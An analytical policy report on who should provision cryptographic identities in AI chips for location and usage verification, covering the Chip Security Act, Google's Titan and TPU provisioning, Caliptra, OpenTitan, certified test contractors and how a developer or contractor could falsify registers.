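### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main attempt to require location checks by law is the Chip Security Act, a US congressional bill meant to curb the smuggling of AI chips to China. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

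The requirement has become looser over time. An August 2025 text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) still called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed doesn't force companies to install tracking technology, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill and used to design chips, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that chip tracking was feasible.

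In June 2026 Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a further version as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, which could differ by region and by company:

- regular audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- regular statements by a company with its headquarters in the United States that all its chips are accounted for;
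- "ping-based location verification", which is a delay check against a trusted server;
- anything else that the department considers good evidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Congress had not passed the Act by 3 December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating new wording for the defence bill in November, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding some chip restrictions. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee also backed a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gives a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures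 will pass. The final wording could differ from Huizenga's.

Huizenga's text appears to reach chips that a developer ships to its own foreign data centres. It applies to any covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, with no exception for a company that keeps ownership. American export law treats sending an item out of the country as an export even if nobody buys it. The text would cover a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to a data centre in Europe only if the shipment counts as a re-export, which depends on whether American export rules apply to that chip. The text doesn't name TPUs, but recent ones probably qualify, because it defines the covered products by their export-control category and their use in data centres.

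But a developer in this position might never have to send a signed report from a chip. The department could accept the company's own statement if the company shows that it has continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A developer that runs its own data centres abroad is an obvious candidate. Google may also have the information to make such a statement. Two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters in 2025 that it already tracks its in-house AI chips, and others in its data centres, for security purposes. Google didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment. Reuters didn't describe the method, so the tracking may or may not involve a delay check. If the account is accurate, it suggests that tracking a large fleet is practical. But Google's tracking gives outsiders no independent evidence, because Google would be reporting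 on itself.

Huizenga's text has other limits that matter for provisioning. It doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. It wouldn't let the department demand a location check that requires physical changes to the hardware, so the department couldn't use that power to order a better key circuit. The duty to have a security mechanism would fall on a foundry only if it also designs the chip. The Act therefore wouldn't specify who should create the keys.

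The department could, however, keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and require designers and manufacturers to supply the data. This would be a register outside the developer's control, though only for chips abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator could move chips before the inspectors arrive. The criticism is fair, and location checks at fixed times have a similar problem, because an owner could bring the chips back for them.

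By Rehman's count, the basic rules would be due a year after the Act passes, and stronger mechanisms might take about four years. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to make companies report failed checks and signs of tampering, but Huizenga's version says only that the rule "may" do so.

### What an international agreement would require

The Act is meant to catch smugglers, so it can reasonably accept the word of a company that keeps its chips under its own control. Governments with an AI treaty would instead worry about that company, or the state behind it. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which the United States and China check each other's compliance, governments are closely involved in AI development, and plenty of money is available for cheating. In that scenario, a developer's statement that all its chips are accounted for would provide little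 assurance.

In Scher and Thiergart's plan for verifying location, the parties first establish where the chips are, either from declarations backed by inspections or by monitoring the factories that make them, and then track them with security cameras or signed location reports. Inspectors could start at once if governments let them in. Signed reports need new chips, or an extra processor next to each existing one, but they don't require access to the building and may reveal only the general area where a chip is. A government might accept that more readily than foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart warn that the great majority of the methods they discuss, which cover much more than location, still need years of research.

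O'Gara and colleagues think the owners could benefit too. A company could show cheaply that it still has its chips, and a government with reliable reports might have less reason to extend export controls to more countries. But they say the hardware would have to resist skilled attackers, possibly including states. The test floor would have to meet the same standard, because a state that can get the keys there doesn't need to attack the finished chips.

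### The four requirements for provisioning

Honest firmware depends on whoever holds the firmware-signing key and whoever checks the updates. For the identities themselves, a verifier needs four things from provisioning:

- **One key per chip.** If two chips share a key, one of them can answer every challenge while the other is in another country or does undeclared work.
- **No copies.** The private key, and any secret from which someone could compute it, must exist only inside the chip. Otherwise a location check may find a server, and a usage report may come from a machine that never did the work.
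- **No false identities.** Every certificate must belong to a key inside a real chip of the stated type. With certificates for chips that don't exist, a developer could credit its declared work to imaginary chips and use the real ones for something else.
- **No unregistered chips.** The register must list every working chip, or the verifier's total will leave out some of the chip-hours.

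## The case for the developer controlling provisioning

A developer has good reasons to provision its own chips, because it designed them and would suffer most if somebody copied their keys. Google does this for Titan, a small security chip in its servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) explains how each Titan gets its identity inside a test contractor's plant without the test equipment receiving the secret. The account is Google's own, but it is unusually detailed, and a developer could apply much of it to an AI chip.

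### How Google provisions Titan inside a contractor's plant

The chips get their keys in a secure room at the contractor's site. The room has a camera in every corner and a badge reader on the door, which should open only in an operational emergency. Machines do all the work with nobody inside. Google says the room meets international security standards (ISO and Common Criteria).

The device that runs the procedure is itself a Titan chip, which Google calls a Scribe. Epoxy with unique markings covers it, so anyone who tampers with it should leave traces. Each new chip goes through these steps:

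1. The chip enters through an enclosure in one wall, and an automated handler presses it onto a "bed of nails", a set of contact pins that supply power and data.
2. The Scribe sends the chip its provisioning firmware. The chip checks the firmware's signature with a public key in its permanent memory.
3. The firmware takes a random number from the chip's own generator and burns it into the fuses. This is the device secret, and the Scribe never receives it.
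4. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and puts the public half in a manifest, a short record of its identity. It authenticates the manifest with a class key that is part of the circuit.
5. The Scribe reads the manifest and signs it with its own key. The signed manifest then goes into a register at Google.

When Google later adds a machine to its network, its servers look up the Titan's public key in that register. According to *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017), a chip can also request a certificate from Google's Titan certificate authority, which issues one only after a quorum of administrators oversees a check against the register. The authority's keys stay offline and also protect the register's contents.

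A quorum protects the Scribes too. Under Google's "k-of-n" rule, any k of n people can act together, but fewer can't. With three of five, for example, two dishonest employees can't act on their own, and the work can continue if two are absent. Google doesn't publish its values of k and n.

One common way to enforce such a rule is to make the secret the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 2x. Three people each get one point on the line: (1, 9), (2, 11) and (3, 13). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the axis at 7. A line through just one of these points could cross the axis anywhere, so one person alone learns nothing about the secret. Real schemes use a different kind of arithmetic, but the idea is the same. Google may do it this way, or it may use equipment that operates only after enough people approve.

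Google registers each Scribe's signing key at an in-person ceremony when the Scribe goes into service. The quorum, working offline, sets up an encrypted copy of the key that only that Scribe can decrypt. The Scribe must fetch this copy from a Google service each time it starts, and it keeps the decrypted key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. A thief who unplugged and stole a Scribe would therefore have a chip with no signing key, and Google's service could refuse to send the encrypted copy again. Because every Scribe has a different key, Google could also tell which chips a suspect Scribe had handled and reject only those.

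This leaves a dishonest contractor with few options. Its staff could try to present a fake chip to the Scribe, but the fake would need the class key to authenticate its manifest, and they would need help from someone with access to the circuit design to get that key.

### What Google has published about keys in TPUs

The procedure above covers Titan, which is a separate chip from the TPU. Google Cloud says Titan can sit alongside a machine-learning accelerator, and Google uses it that way. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs AI models on TPUs while keeping users' data private. Google extended its security architecture to TPU hardware for this service, starting with the sixth generation. The service checks its machines using keys that a factory provisioned and bound to Titan.

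A key in Titan identifies a machine or a board. It is less useful for counting TPUs, because someone could move the Titan chip to another board or connect different TPUs to it. Google Cloud also acknowledges that an attacker can bypass a separate security chip by tampering with the relatively slow connection between it and the chip it protects. A verifier would therefore prefer a key inside the TPU.

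Recent TPUs probably have a root of trust, a security block within the chip. Google says its Caliptra block serves chips including TPUs, and Google (2025) lists an "integrated root-of-trust" in its Hot Chips conference slides on Ironwood. Neither source explains how that block gets its secret, and Google doesn't appear to have published an explanation elsewhere. The Titan procedure is the best public evidence of how Google would provision TPUs, but it doesn't establish that Google does the same for them, or that Google could keep up the same precautions at several foundries and packaging firms.

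### Who signs the certificates in Caliptra's three scenarios

Google and Microsoft engineers have also set out who should do what when a company builds Caliptra into a chip. Trippel and colleagues distinguish three scenarios by the relationship between the vendor, which supplies the chip, and the owner, which will run it.

| Scenario | Whose test equipment provisions the secret | Who signs the certificate | What the owner receives |
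|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and owner are the same company | The owner's | The owner, during production or later from a secure database | A chip it has provisioned itself |
| Vendor builds for one owner | The vendor's | The owner, when the chip arrives | A chip with a secret but no certificate |
| Vendor sells on the open market | The vendor's | The vendor | A fully provisioned chip, to which it can add field entropy |

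Google could be in any of these three scenarios. The first fits a TPU that Google provisions and keeps. The second would fit better if Broadcom or MediaTek ran the test equipment for a TPU. The third applies once Google sells TPUs to other companies, because Google is the vendor of those chips. SemiAnalysis, an analyst newsletter, estimates that Anthropic has committed to more than a million Ironwood chips and is buying about 400,000 of them and renting the rest.

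Google would sign the certificates in all three cases, as the owner in the first two and as the vendor in the third. It makes sense that no outside party signs, since the engineers wrote the guidance for companies that want to protect their own chips.

The scenarios differ in what other companies know. A vendor that builds chips for one owner sends the owner a certificate request for each chip and can keep its own list of the requests. If the vendor were willing to share that list, a verifier could compare it with the owner's register. When the vendor and the owner are the same company, there may be no second list. That company can also collect the requests in a database and sign them later, away from the chips, so the person who approves the signatures may never have seen the test floor.

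A second safeguard disappears when the chip's vendor and owner are the same company. CHIPS Alliance requires both to sign Caliptra's firmware so that neither can change it alone, but a developer that makes chips for itself supplies both signatures.

### Why a developer wants to keep control

Google Cloud says a machine can't join the production environment if its startup software fails a signature check, and that hardware identities help ensure the fleet contains only validated machines. Google's systems also use the Titan identity to decide which machines, and which jobs on them, should get other secrets and keys. An attacker with a copy of a genuine Titan's secret might be able to get those secrets and keys on their own machine.

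Cloud companies have millions of servers, too many to inspect individually, so Google can't rely on inspection to confirm that its machines are its own. McLellan (2018), in *Google's Titan*, reports a talk in which Scott Johnson, a Google engineer, asked, "how do we even know it is our equipment?" By McLellan's account, Google was worried about governments and organised crime, and there had been stories of the American National Security Agency intercepting shipments of Cisco routers to add spying equipment. These threats give Google a strong reason to provision its chips carefully.

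A developer also has reason not to leave the job to its contractors. OpenTitan's design assumes that contractors can't be trusted with secrets and gives them as few as possible. The OpenTitan provisioning appliance runs only signed software, and it must authenticate itself to a cloud service before it receives the encrypted material it needs to sign certificates. The chip loads only provisioning software with a valid signature. These measures let the contractor operate the line without being able to read the keys or replace the software that makes them.

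The assumption may be unfair to some contractors, but it is prudent. TSMC makes chips for several competing developers, and a company that held the keys for all of them would be an attractive target for thieves. A developer can also use the same procedure at every plant it works with. If each foundry and packaging firm ran its own scheme, a weakness at any of them would affect part of the fleet.

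Then there is the matter of repairs. A chip's identity has to remain useful for years, during which somebody will probably find a bug in its firmware. Titan deals with this by mixing a fingerprint of the firmware into its keys. In outline:

- current key = KDF(device secret, fingerprint of the firmware)

When Google fixes a firmware bug, the firmware's fingerprint changes and a patched chip computes a new key. Google can then issue a certificate for that key, which Savagaonkar and Porter say only patched chips can use. A chip with the old firmware can't compute the new key, so Google can shut it out by refusing the old key. The firmware also has a security version number, which Google raises when it fixes a vulnerability. The hardware can report this number reliably even if earlier firmware had flaws.

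OpenTitan supports an even more precise method, in which a chip signs its own certificate and the certificate is valid only if it appears in a trusted register. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the chipmaker can revoke these certificates more selectively than ones from a shared issuer, and can replace a certificate in the field after an emergency firmware update. This is quickest if one company understands the design, writes the patch and controls the register. Replacing the certificate doesn't help if someone has copied the device secret, because they can also compute the new key.

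Google began shipping devices with security chips from other suppliers in 2009. By 2014 it had decided to design its own, because the suppliers gave it little or no access to the source code and it wanted "full visibility and control" over the security of its products, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). McLellan adds that Google wanted to be able to audit the chip and respond faster to new attacks.

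OpenTitan, which Google helped to start, suggests that a developer can control provisioning without secrecy. Its design is public, and another company, Nuvoton, makes the chips for Google. But Google's customers and regulators still can't see how a particular chip got its secret, so the open design gives them only part of what Google wanted for itself.

### Why an issuer can't vouch for itself

Titan's provisioning guards against thieves, contractors and a few rogue employees, but Google acting as a company would have a way round each safeguard.

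| Safeguard | Whom it stops | How Google itself could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is in the room | Contractor's staff who want to handle the chips | Set up another Scribe somewhere else |
| The chip makes its own secret | Anyone who records the test equipment's data | Approve provisioning firmware that sends the secret out or picks a predictable one |
| The chip authenticates its manifest | An outsider with a fake chip | Compute the authentication code on a server, using the class key from the design |
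| The Scribe loses its key without power | A thief who takes the Scribe | Have the quorum register an extra Scribe |
| Important steps need a quorum | A few dishonest employees | Get enough members to agree |
| Servers check a central register | Someone who connects an unknown machine | Give outsiders an edited copy |

There is no evidence that Google has done any of these things. But if a developer certified a key on an ordinary server, or left chips out of the register it showed the verifier, every signature the verifier checked would still be valid.

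Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little those signatures tell the verifier:

- odds of fraud after the check = odds before × (chance of valid signatures if there is fraud ÷ chance of valid signatures if there isn't)

Suppose the verifier starts with odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) that the developer is cheating. A competent developer that controls the issuer's key can make every signature valid whether it cheats or not. Valid signatures are therefore equally likely either way, and the odds are still 1 to 9 after a million of them. Now suppose the suspect is a smuggler with a fake chip and no access to the issuer's key or to a stolen device secret. The chance that the fake produces a valid signature is practically zero, so one valid signature almost rules out the fraud. Google can therefore learn a great deal about a stranger's machine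 from this check, but a regulator can't use it to find out whether Google is honest.

Replacing the certificates with a register doesn't help. OpenTitan points out that trusting a register is no different from trusting the chipmaker's certificate system. Its rules allow only authenticated parties to add entries, but the developer would be an authenticated party.

Google's privacy service has the same limitation. Its attestation is "internal-facing", meaning that Google's servers check each machine using Google's keystore and a list of approved values that Google maintains. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Google hired the security consultancy to review parts of the system, beginning in the spring of 2025. The consultants thought well of the protection against outsiders, and found that Google had robustly limited the risk to users' data unless Google, "as a whole organization",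 decides to compromise it (NCC Group, 2025). The review concerned users' privacy, but a treaty partner would have to make the same exception for chip identities.

Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in future releases, to reduce the risk of undetectable changes to the system. That would be an improvement, because experts could confirm that the machines they were shown ran the software Google had approved. They still couldn't conclude that each key was inside a genuine chip, or that they had seen every machine, because they would be relying on Google's information for both.

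Apple, which has a strong bargaining position, didn't rely on Google alone when it moved some of its private AI processing into Google's data centres in 2026. Titan is a key component of that system (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*), but Apple keeps its own ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in it, and can add entries but not change old ones. Software that could leak users' data also has to pass checks based on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*.

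Apple could ask for this partly because the machines contain Intel processors and Nvidia chips as well as Titan, but a verifier checking a TPU might find only Google's security hardware. Apple also needs to know only about the machines that handle its users' data, while a treaty partner would want to know about all the others.

### Whether false entries would damage the developer's own security

A developer can reply that cheating would be foolish because its own security depends on these identities. If it certified keys held in software, someone could steal one and pose as a genuine chip. CHIPS Alliance similarly argues that vendors using Caliptra have an incentive to protect the identity system because it secures confidential computing and the return of faulty chips.

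The reply has some force if everyone relies on the same certificates, because deceiving a regulator could then put Google's customers at risk. Suppose Google's main issuer certified a false TPU identity to deceive a regulator, and a customer's software accepted any TPU with a certificate from that issuer. Someone who stole the key for that false identity could impersonate a TPU to the customer and perhaps obtain the customer's data.

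But the developer can keep the false entries away from its own systems. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and wants to use 20,000 of them for undeclared work:

1. Its internal register lists the real keys of all 100,000 chips. The company's network accepts these and no others.
2. The register for the verifier lists the real keys of 80,000 chips and 20,000 false keys, which are only files on a server.
3. When the verifier sends out challenges, 80,000 chips and the server answer them. The total is 100,000, which matches the number of chips the company says it bought.
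4. If a thief steals the false keys, the company's network rejects them. The thief can use them only to fool the verifier.

The 20,000 hidden chips remain as secure as before, because the company's own systems still check their real keys. If the company had to use its main issuer for both sets, it could put the false certificates on an internal revocation list. That would protect its own network but not a customer who never saw the list, so a separate issuer would be safer.

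Separate identities for outsiders wouldn't look suspicious, because the security designs already provide for them. In Caliptra, an owner can have its own certificate authority sign a chip's identity key in addition to the vendor's, and CHIPS Alliance leaves it to owners and users to decide which certificate to trust. OpenTitan goes further and, for privacy, reserves the owner's certificate for the owner's own systems and requires separate identities for uses that involve several outside services. A chip can derive any number of keys for this purpose, and they look random to anyone who doesn't have the chip's secrets. A developer could therefore truthfully say that the keys on the verifier's register differ from the ones it uses internally, and that this is normal practice.

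Leaving chips off the verifier's register is even safer for the developer, because it requires no false keys that a thief could steal.

Fraud would still carry risks for the developer. Members of the quorum might have to approve the second issuer, engineers would have to run the server with the false keys, and the people who operated the hidden chips might wonder why no inspector ever asked about them. Any of these people could reveal the fraud. The company might also leave evidence in its own records. Titan can sign audit logs together with a counter that only goes up, so even an employee with full access to a machine can't delete an entry unnoticed. An investigator with a court order might find such a log useful, but a verifier who has only the developer's answers would never see it. The fraud would severely damage the company's reputation only if somebody discovered it.

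A verifier could try to rely on the developer's self-interest by requiring a single register, so that only chips on the verifier's list could join the company's network. The developer could then hide a chip only by running it without the protection the rest of the fleet has. But enforcing this rule would require someone independent to inspect the network's access controls and check that the company had no second network. Public logs and random sampling of chips might expose false entries less intrusively, but in both cases the evidence would have to come from somewhere other than the developer's signature.

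## The case for the foundry or test contractor controlling provisioning

A developer would find it harder to certify false identities if each identity needed another company's signature. Its contractors are obvious candidates to sign, because they already handle the chips and don't operate them. Nobody appears to have published an argument for letting a foundry or test contractor issue the identities of in-house AI chips, so the case must rely on what contractors do for other products, mainly the security chips in phones, bank cards and passports.

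### Why a contractor could be a good issuer

If TSMC or ASE signs the certificates, a developer that wants false identities to cover for hidden chips has to persuade another company to vouch for keys that never came from that company's test floor. The contractor would share the legal risk and get no use out of the hidden chips. This restores much of the check that exists when a merchant chipmaker sells to a cloud company.

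A contractor can also confirm first-hand that a key came out of a physical chip, because its test equipment makes electrical contact with every chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Aftkhar Aslam, who runs the chip-data company yieldWerx, calls the tester the natural "root of trust" for signing certificates of authenticity. He adds that the tester shouldn't do this alone, and that the factory's data systems should manage the certificates.

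Plants that handle security chips keep close track of them too. UTAC (2020), a test contractor in Singapore, describes "zero balancing", in which it traces every die through every step and accounts for each as a good part or a reject. Couriers inside the plant use locked trolleys and work in pairs.

Another advantage is that one contractor serves several rivals. TSMC makes chips for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, so by approving one procedure there, a verifier could cover much of what all four produce. TSMC made 11,878 different products for 522 customers in 2024, according to the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Hsinchu Fab5 Fab12A Certification Report* (2025), a water-use audit of two of its plants. Each customer would have reason to watch how TSMC treated the others. If TSMC were found to have signed false identities for one of the four developers, a verifier would have to doubt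 the certificates of the other three as well.

The cost looks manageable. PUFsecurity (2022) puts the price of loading keys during wafer or final test at $0.50 to $2 a chip, plus the cost of an audited secure room. At that price, loading keys into 7 million chips, Google's reported target for 2028, would cost $3.5 million to $14 million a year. The figure isn't specific to AI chips, but PUFsecurity has no reason to understate it because it sells a technology that avoids the expense.

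Contractors already provision identity credentials for simpler products. *Provisioning device identity in the manufacturing supply chain*, an Amazon Web Services guide for makers of connected devices, notes that contract manufacturers may offer to inject unique credentials into each device.

### What a security-site certificate examines

By February 2024, ten TSMC factories had security certificates from BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They include Fab 18A, Fab 18B and Advanced Backend Fab 6A, which handles later stages of production. ASE has a certificate for seven buildings in Kaohsiung, where it packages security chips and tests wafers and finished parts, according to BSI's *Advanced Semiconductor Engineering Inc. Kaohsiung Factory (ASEKH)*. Amkor, another large test contractor, has one for three sites in Taiwan. BSI's *Amkor Taiwan* (2025) lists "pre-personalisation",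 the loading of a chip's first data and sometimes its keys, among the services covered.

These certificates follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The operator of a plant applies to BSI and writes a site security target, which describes what the plant protects, against whom, and what it assumes. An independent laboratory then checks whether the plant's precautions are adequate and whether staff follow them. BSI's *Site certification* explains that the usual purpose is to save work later. When a company wants to certify a bank-card chip made at the plant, the evaluators can reuse the site's result.

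The laboratories work from a common list of precautions. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), written by security agencies from six European countries, covers physical security, staff, access to computer systems and incident handling, among other things. The requirements are meant to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the product against highly capable attackers. The EU approved a version of the list for its own certification scheme (ENISA, *Minimum Site Security Requirements*, 2023).

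Many of the plants advertise "EAL6", the second highest of seven levels. Certifying a product at that level involves a deep examination of its design, but UTAC explains that only the parts of the standard that cover production and the product's life cycle apply to a site. A verifier therefore can't conclude from TSMC's EAL6 certificates that a chip made there has a sound random-number generator, or any security circuit at all.

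The threats that a site prepares for matter even more to a verifier. *Site Security Target for ASE ChungLi Lite* (Chen, 2020) lists them for another ASE factory in Taiwan: amateur burglars, professional thieves, hackers, careless trainees, staff or subcontractors who go where they shouldn't, employees who take bribes, and attacks on shipments. The list doesn't include the client who orders the chips. ASE instead assumes that the client sends its test data securely and that the chip's own protections work. UTAC likewise makes the client responsible for the secure behaviour of the test programs that the client supplies.

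An evaluator could therefore do the job properly and still find no problems at a plant where the client's own program copies every key. A company that makes bank cards wants to know that the plant will keep the company's secrets from outsiders, and it doesn't need protection from itself.

The certificates also have narrower limits. The certificate in BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2024) applies only to the named site, and BSI states that it is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. Authorities in other countries don't automatically recognise a site certificate but decide case by case whether to reuse the results. Its scope can also be limited to a single stage of the work. UTAC's security target for a second plant in Singapore, for example, covers only wafer bumping, which puts the solder contacts on the dies.

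A certified plant may also make ordinary chips without following the secure procedures. UTAC, for example, handles secured and non-secured chips in the same building. TSMC presents its certification as a service for customers who make products such as passports, identity cards and payment cards. A verifier would need to check whether TPUs go through the secure process or only through the same factory.

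### How contractors stay away from the keys

Amkor's K3 plant in Incheon, South Korea, shows how little a contractor may know about the secrets it loads. The plant had an accreditation from the GSMA, the association of mobile operators, for work on the identity modules that phones use to connect to a network. The accreditation ran until July 2025. Its notes describe the process in some detail:

1. Qualcomm, the American designer of phone chips, generates the security credentials at its own site in San Diego.
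2. Qualcomm encrypts the data and sends it to a computer system inside Amkor's plant that Amkor's customer supplied and manages.
3. An Amkor tester runs a test program that also comes from the customer.
4. The data stays encrypted until a loader inside the chip writes it into the chip.

Amkor has no access to the keys that would decrypt the data, and it treats the whole mechanism as a "black-box". The auditors did not examine key handling at the plant. The GSMA treats Qualcomm's site as a separate supporting site with its own expiry date, so someone presumably examined key handling there. Amkor could still tell a verifier how many chips its tester had processed, but it couldn't confirm what was put into any of them.

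UTAC has a similar arrangement. The customer transfers a set of keys to a "black box" server in UTAC's building, and the tester fetches a key from the server for each chip. UTAC provides the locked room and an isolated network, while the customer controls the server. Chen writes that a client can place its own network equipment in a secured space within one of the most restricted areas of ASE's ChungLi factory.

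These contractors keep the chips physically secure but don't have access to the secrets inside them. Chip companies want this separation because chips reach test contractors with many debugging and test connections still open. Radical Notion's *CWE-1297*, a copy of an entry in a public catalogue of security weaknesses, treats it as a product flaw if a contractor can then read confidential information from the chip. OpenTitan also distrusts contractors. A verifier that asked contractors to control identities would be asking the industry to undo this deliberate separation.

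TSMC doesn't appear to offer key provisioning. According to TSMC's *Information Security*, its Common Criteria certification covers everything from mask design and wafer production to wafer testing, storage, shipment and scrap. Neither that page nor TSMC's reports on its certified factories mentions creating identity keys or issuing device certificates, though TSMC may do this privately for some customers. Developers can readily get components for TSMC's processes instead, such as NeoFuse, a memory block that its supplier promotes for key management and device authentication in a press release carried by AnySilicon.

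Contractors change their plants when a customer asks. Evertiq, a trade news site, reports that the chip company NXP was a main reason GlobalFoundries had its Dresden factory certified. GlobalFoundries spent between €1 million and €10 million over two years to upgrade its security and computer systems. If Google or a government wanted TSMC to sign certificates, the lack of an existing service probably wouldn't be the main obstacle.

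### Intel's certificate flow

Intel has published a procedure that comes closer to what a verifier would need. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe how a chip in a test contractor's factory can get a certificate from an issuer somewhere else:

1. The chip gets its key pair during wafer test. The pair can come from physical variation in the silicon (a PUF) or from a seed that the chip's random-number generator produces. Alternatively, Intel's key generation facility can make the pair in advance, and the factory then injects it.
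2. The tester reads the public key. The factory combines it with the chip's unique identifier in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a key that the next stage already trusts.
3. The manifest goes over a secure connection to a Certificate Generation Facility, which turns each public key into a certificate request.
4. A certificate authority signs the certificate. Its root, the key at the top of the chain of signatures, can be one that the facility keeps in HSMs with no network connection, or the customer can supply its own.
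5. The certificate returns to the factory, which writes it into the chip's fuses or flash memory. Once the chip is complete, the factory disables access to the place where the certificate is stored.

If the chip makes its own key, no secret leaves it in any of these steps. The facility that issues the certificates handles only public information, so it could be in another building, company or country. Intel presents the arrangement as ordinary manufacturing practice, which is useful evidence for anyone who wants to separate the signer from the factory.

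But whom a verifier has to trust depends on which options in the procedure the customer chooses. If the keys are made on the chip and certified under Intel's root, the certificate comes from a company that neither designed nor operates the chip, assuming the customer is a developer such as Google. If they are certified under the customer's root, the developer is again vouching for itself. If the keys are made in advance, Intel's facility has had the private keys, and a verifier has to trust that it deleted them. Chowdhury and colleagues rate PUFs among the most effective options but recommend keys made in advance as cheap and flexible, and customers who care about cost may choose those.

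Step 3 also has a gap. Normally, the requester signs a certificate request with the private key to prove that it has the key. Intel's facility writes the request itself from the manifest, and in none of the published steps does the chip prove that it holds the private key. The issuer therefore relies on whoever signed the manifest. If the developer's software compiles the manifest on the test floor, it could include public keys from a server, and Intel would unknowingly certify them.

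### When a contractor signs under the developer's root

The closest thing to a published argument for having contractors sign is a scheme that Tom Katsioulas, chief executive of Archon Design Solutions, describes in Semiconductor Engineering. Each company that handles a product signs a certificate for its own stage. The foundry's certificate for a die records the wafer, the manufacturing process, the test results and, if there is one, a public key. The test contractor then signs a certificate for the packaged chip that links to the foundry's and, if the chip has a root of trust, ties the package to the die's key. The companies that build the boards and complete machines add their own certificates in the same way.

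Each contractor sees only part of the process, and linked certificates would help with this. When ASE packages a TPU that TSMC made, TSMC knows how many dies left its factory and ASE knows how many arrived, but ASE can't tell whether TSMC sent more dies to another packaging firm. Linked certificates would let a verifier follow one chip through both companies, but only if both took part.

Katsioulas wants the foundry to sign under the chip vendor's "trust anchor". This is a drawback for a verifier, because every signature then leads back to the vendor's own root. *Secure Identification using MCU Device Certificates*, from the small-processor designer Silicon Labs, describes a similar arrangement. The company places a factory certificate and a batch certificate between its root and each chip's certificate. This delegates routine signing and keeps the root's private key out of everyday use.

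Suppose Google did the same with TSMC. Google's root would sign a certificate for "TSMC factory 1", and that factory's key would sign each chip's certificate. Google could also create a key for "TSMC factory 2", keep it in California and use it to certify false chip identities that were only files on a server. A verifier who traced the signatures on a false identity would reach Google's root and find nothing wrong. To prevent this, the verifier would have to get TSMC's public key from TSMC and reject certificates signed with any other key. A contractor's signature is therefore independent evidence only if the verifier can check it without the developer's help.

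Even the version under the vendor's root may not be adopted, since Semiconductor Engineering calls it unclear whether the industry will accept a system of certificates. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions has seen estimates of at least $100,000 per factory to set up one shared ledger. Several experts also think that packaging plants are behind wafer factories in tracking their parts. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne, which makes test equipment, points out that later analysis can reclassify a good chip as bad after it has left the tester. A contractor that signed too early would have to revoke some of its certificates. Several experts still expect high-performance computing to lead adoption, because its chips combine parts from several suppliers.

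### Whether a contractor would refuse a customer

A contractor gets its income from the company whose claims it would be checking. Suppose a developer provides 10% of a contractor's revenue and threatens to leave unless the contractor signs some false identities. Refusing would cost the contractor 10% of its revenue. Agreeing would cost nothing unless the fraud came to light, at which point other customers might leave. Ignoring fines and the fate of the developer's own orders, agreeing pays if:

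- chance of discovery × share of revenue lost on discovery < 10%

If discovery drove away every other customer, the contractor would lose 90% of its revenue, so it would expect to profit from agreeing only if the chance of discovery was below about 11%. If discovery drove away a quarter of that business, the contractor would lose 22.5% of its revenue and would expect to profit at any chance below about 44%. Reputation therefore protects a verifier well in the first case but rather poorly in the second.

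Which of these is closer to the truth probably depends on the contractor. Amkor works with more than 300 chip companies, foundries and equipment makers, according to Siemens' *Amkor Technology*, and its customers could use other contractors. TSMC's customers have few alternatives for the most advanced chips, so it might lose less business after a scandal. What customers check for also matters. In 2023 TSMC answered security questionnaires from 21 customers and passed six customers' reviews, but these concerned its protection of the customers' own information, and a contractor could help Google deceive a government without leaking anybody's designs.

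However, the developer's threat to leave may not be credible. TSMC's advanced packaging lines are reportedly full through 2027, so it could sell any abandoned capacity to another customer. Google would also have to apply pressure through Broadcom if Broadcom places the TPU orders. Google has more power over test contractors, because it already uses more than one packaging firm and could shift orders between them. Amkor's *Innovative test solutions for diverse semiconductor system applications* claims the top position among test contractors for AI processors, so there is competition for the work. Other commercial ties complicate the relationship between developers and contractors. For example, AMD notes that ASE, which packages its processors, also uses AMD hardware in its own business.

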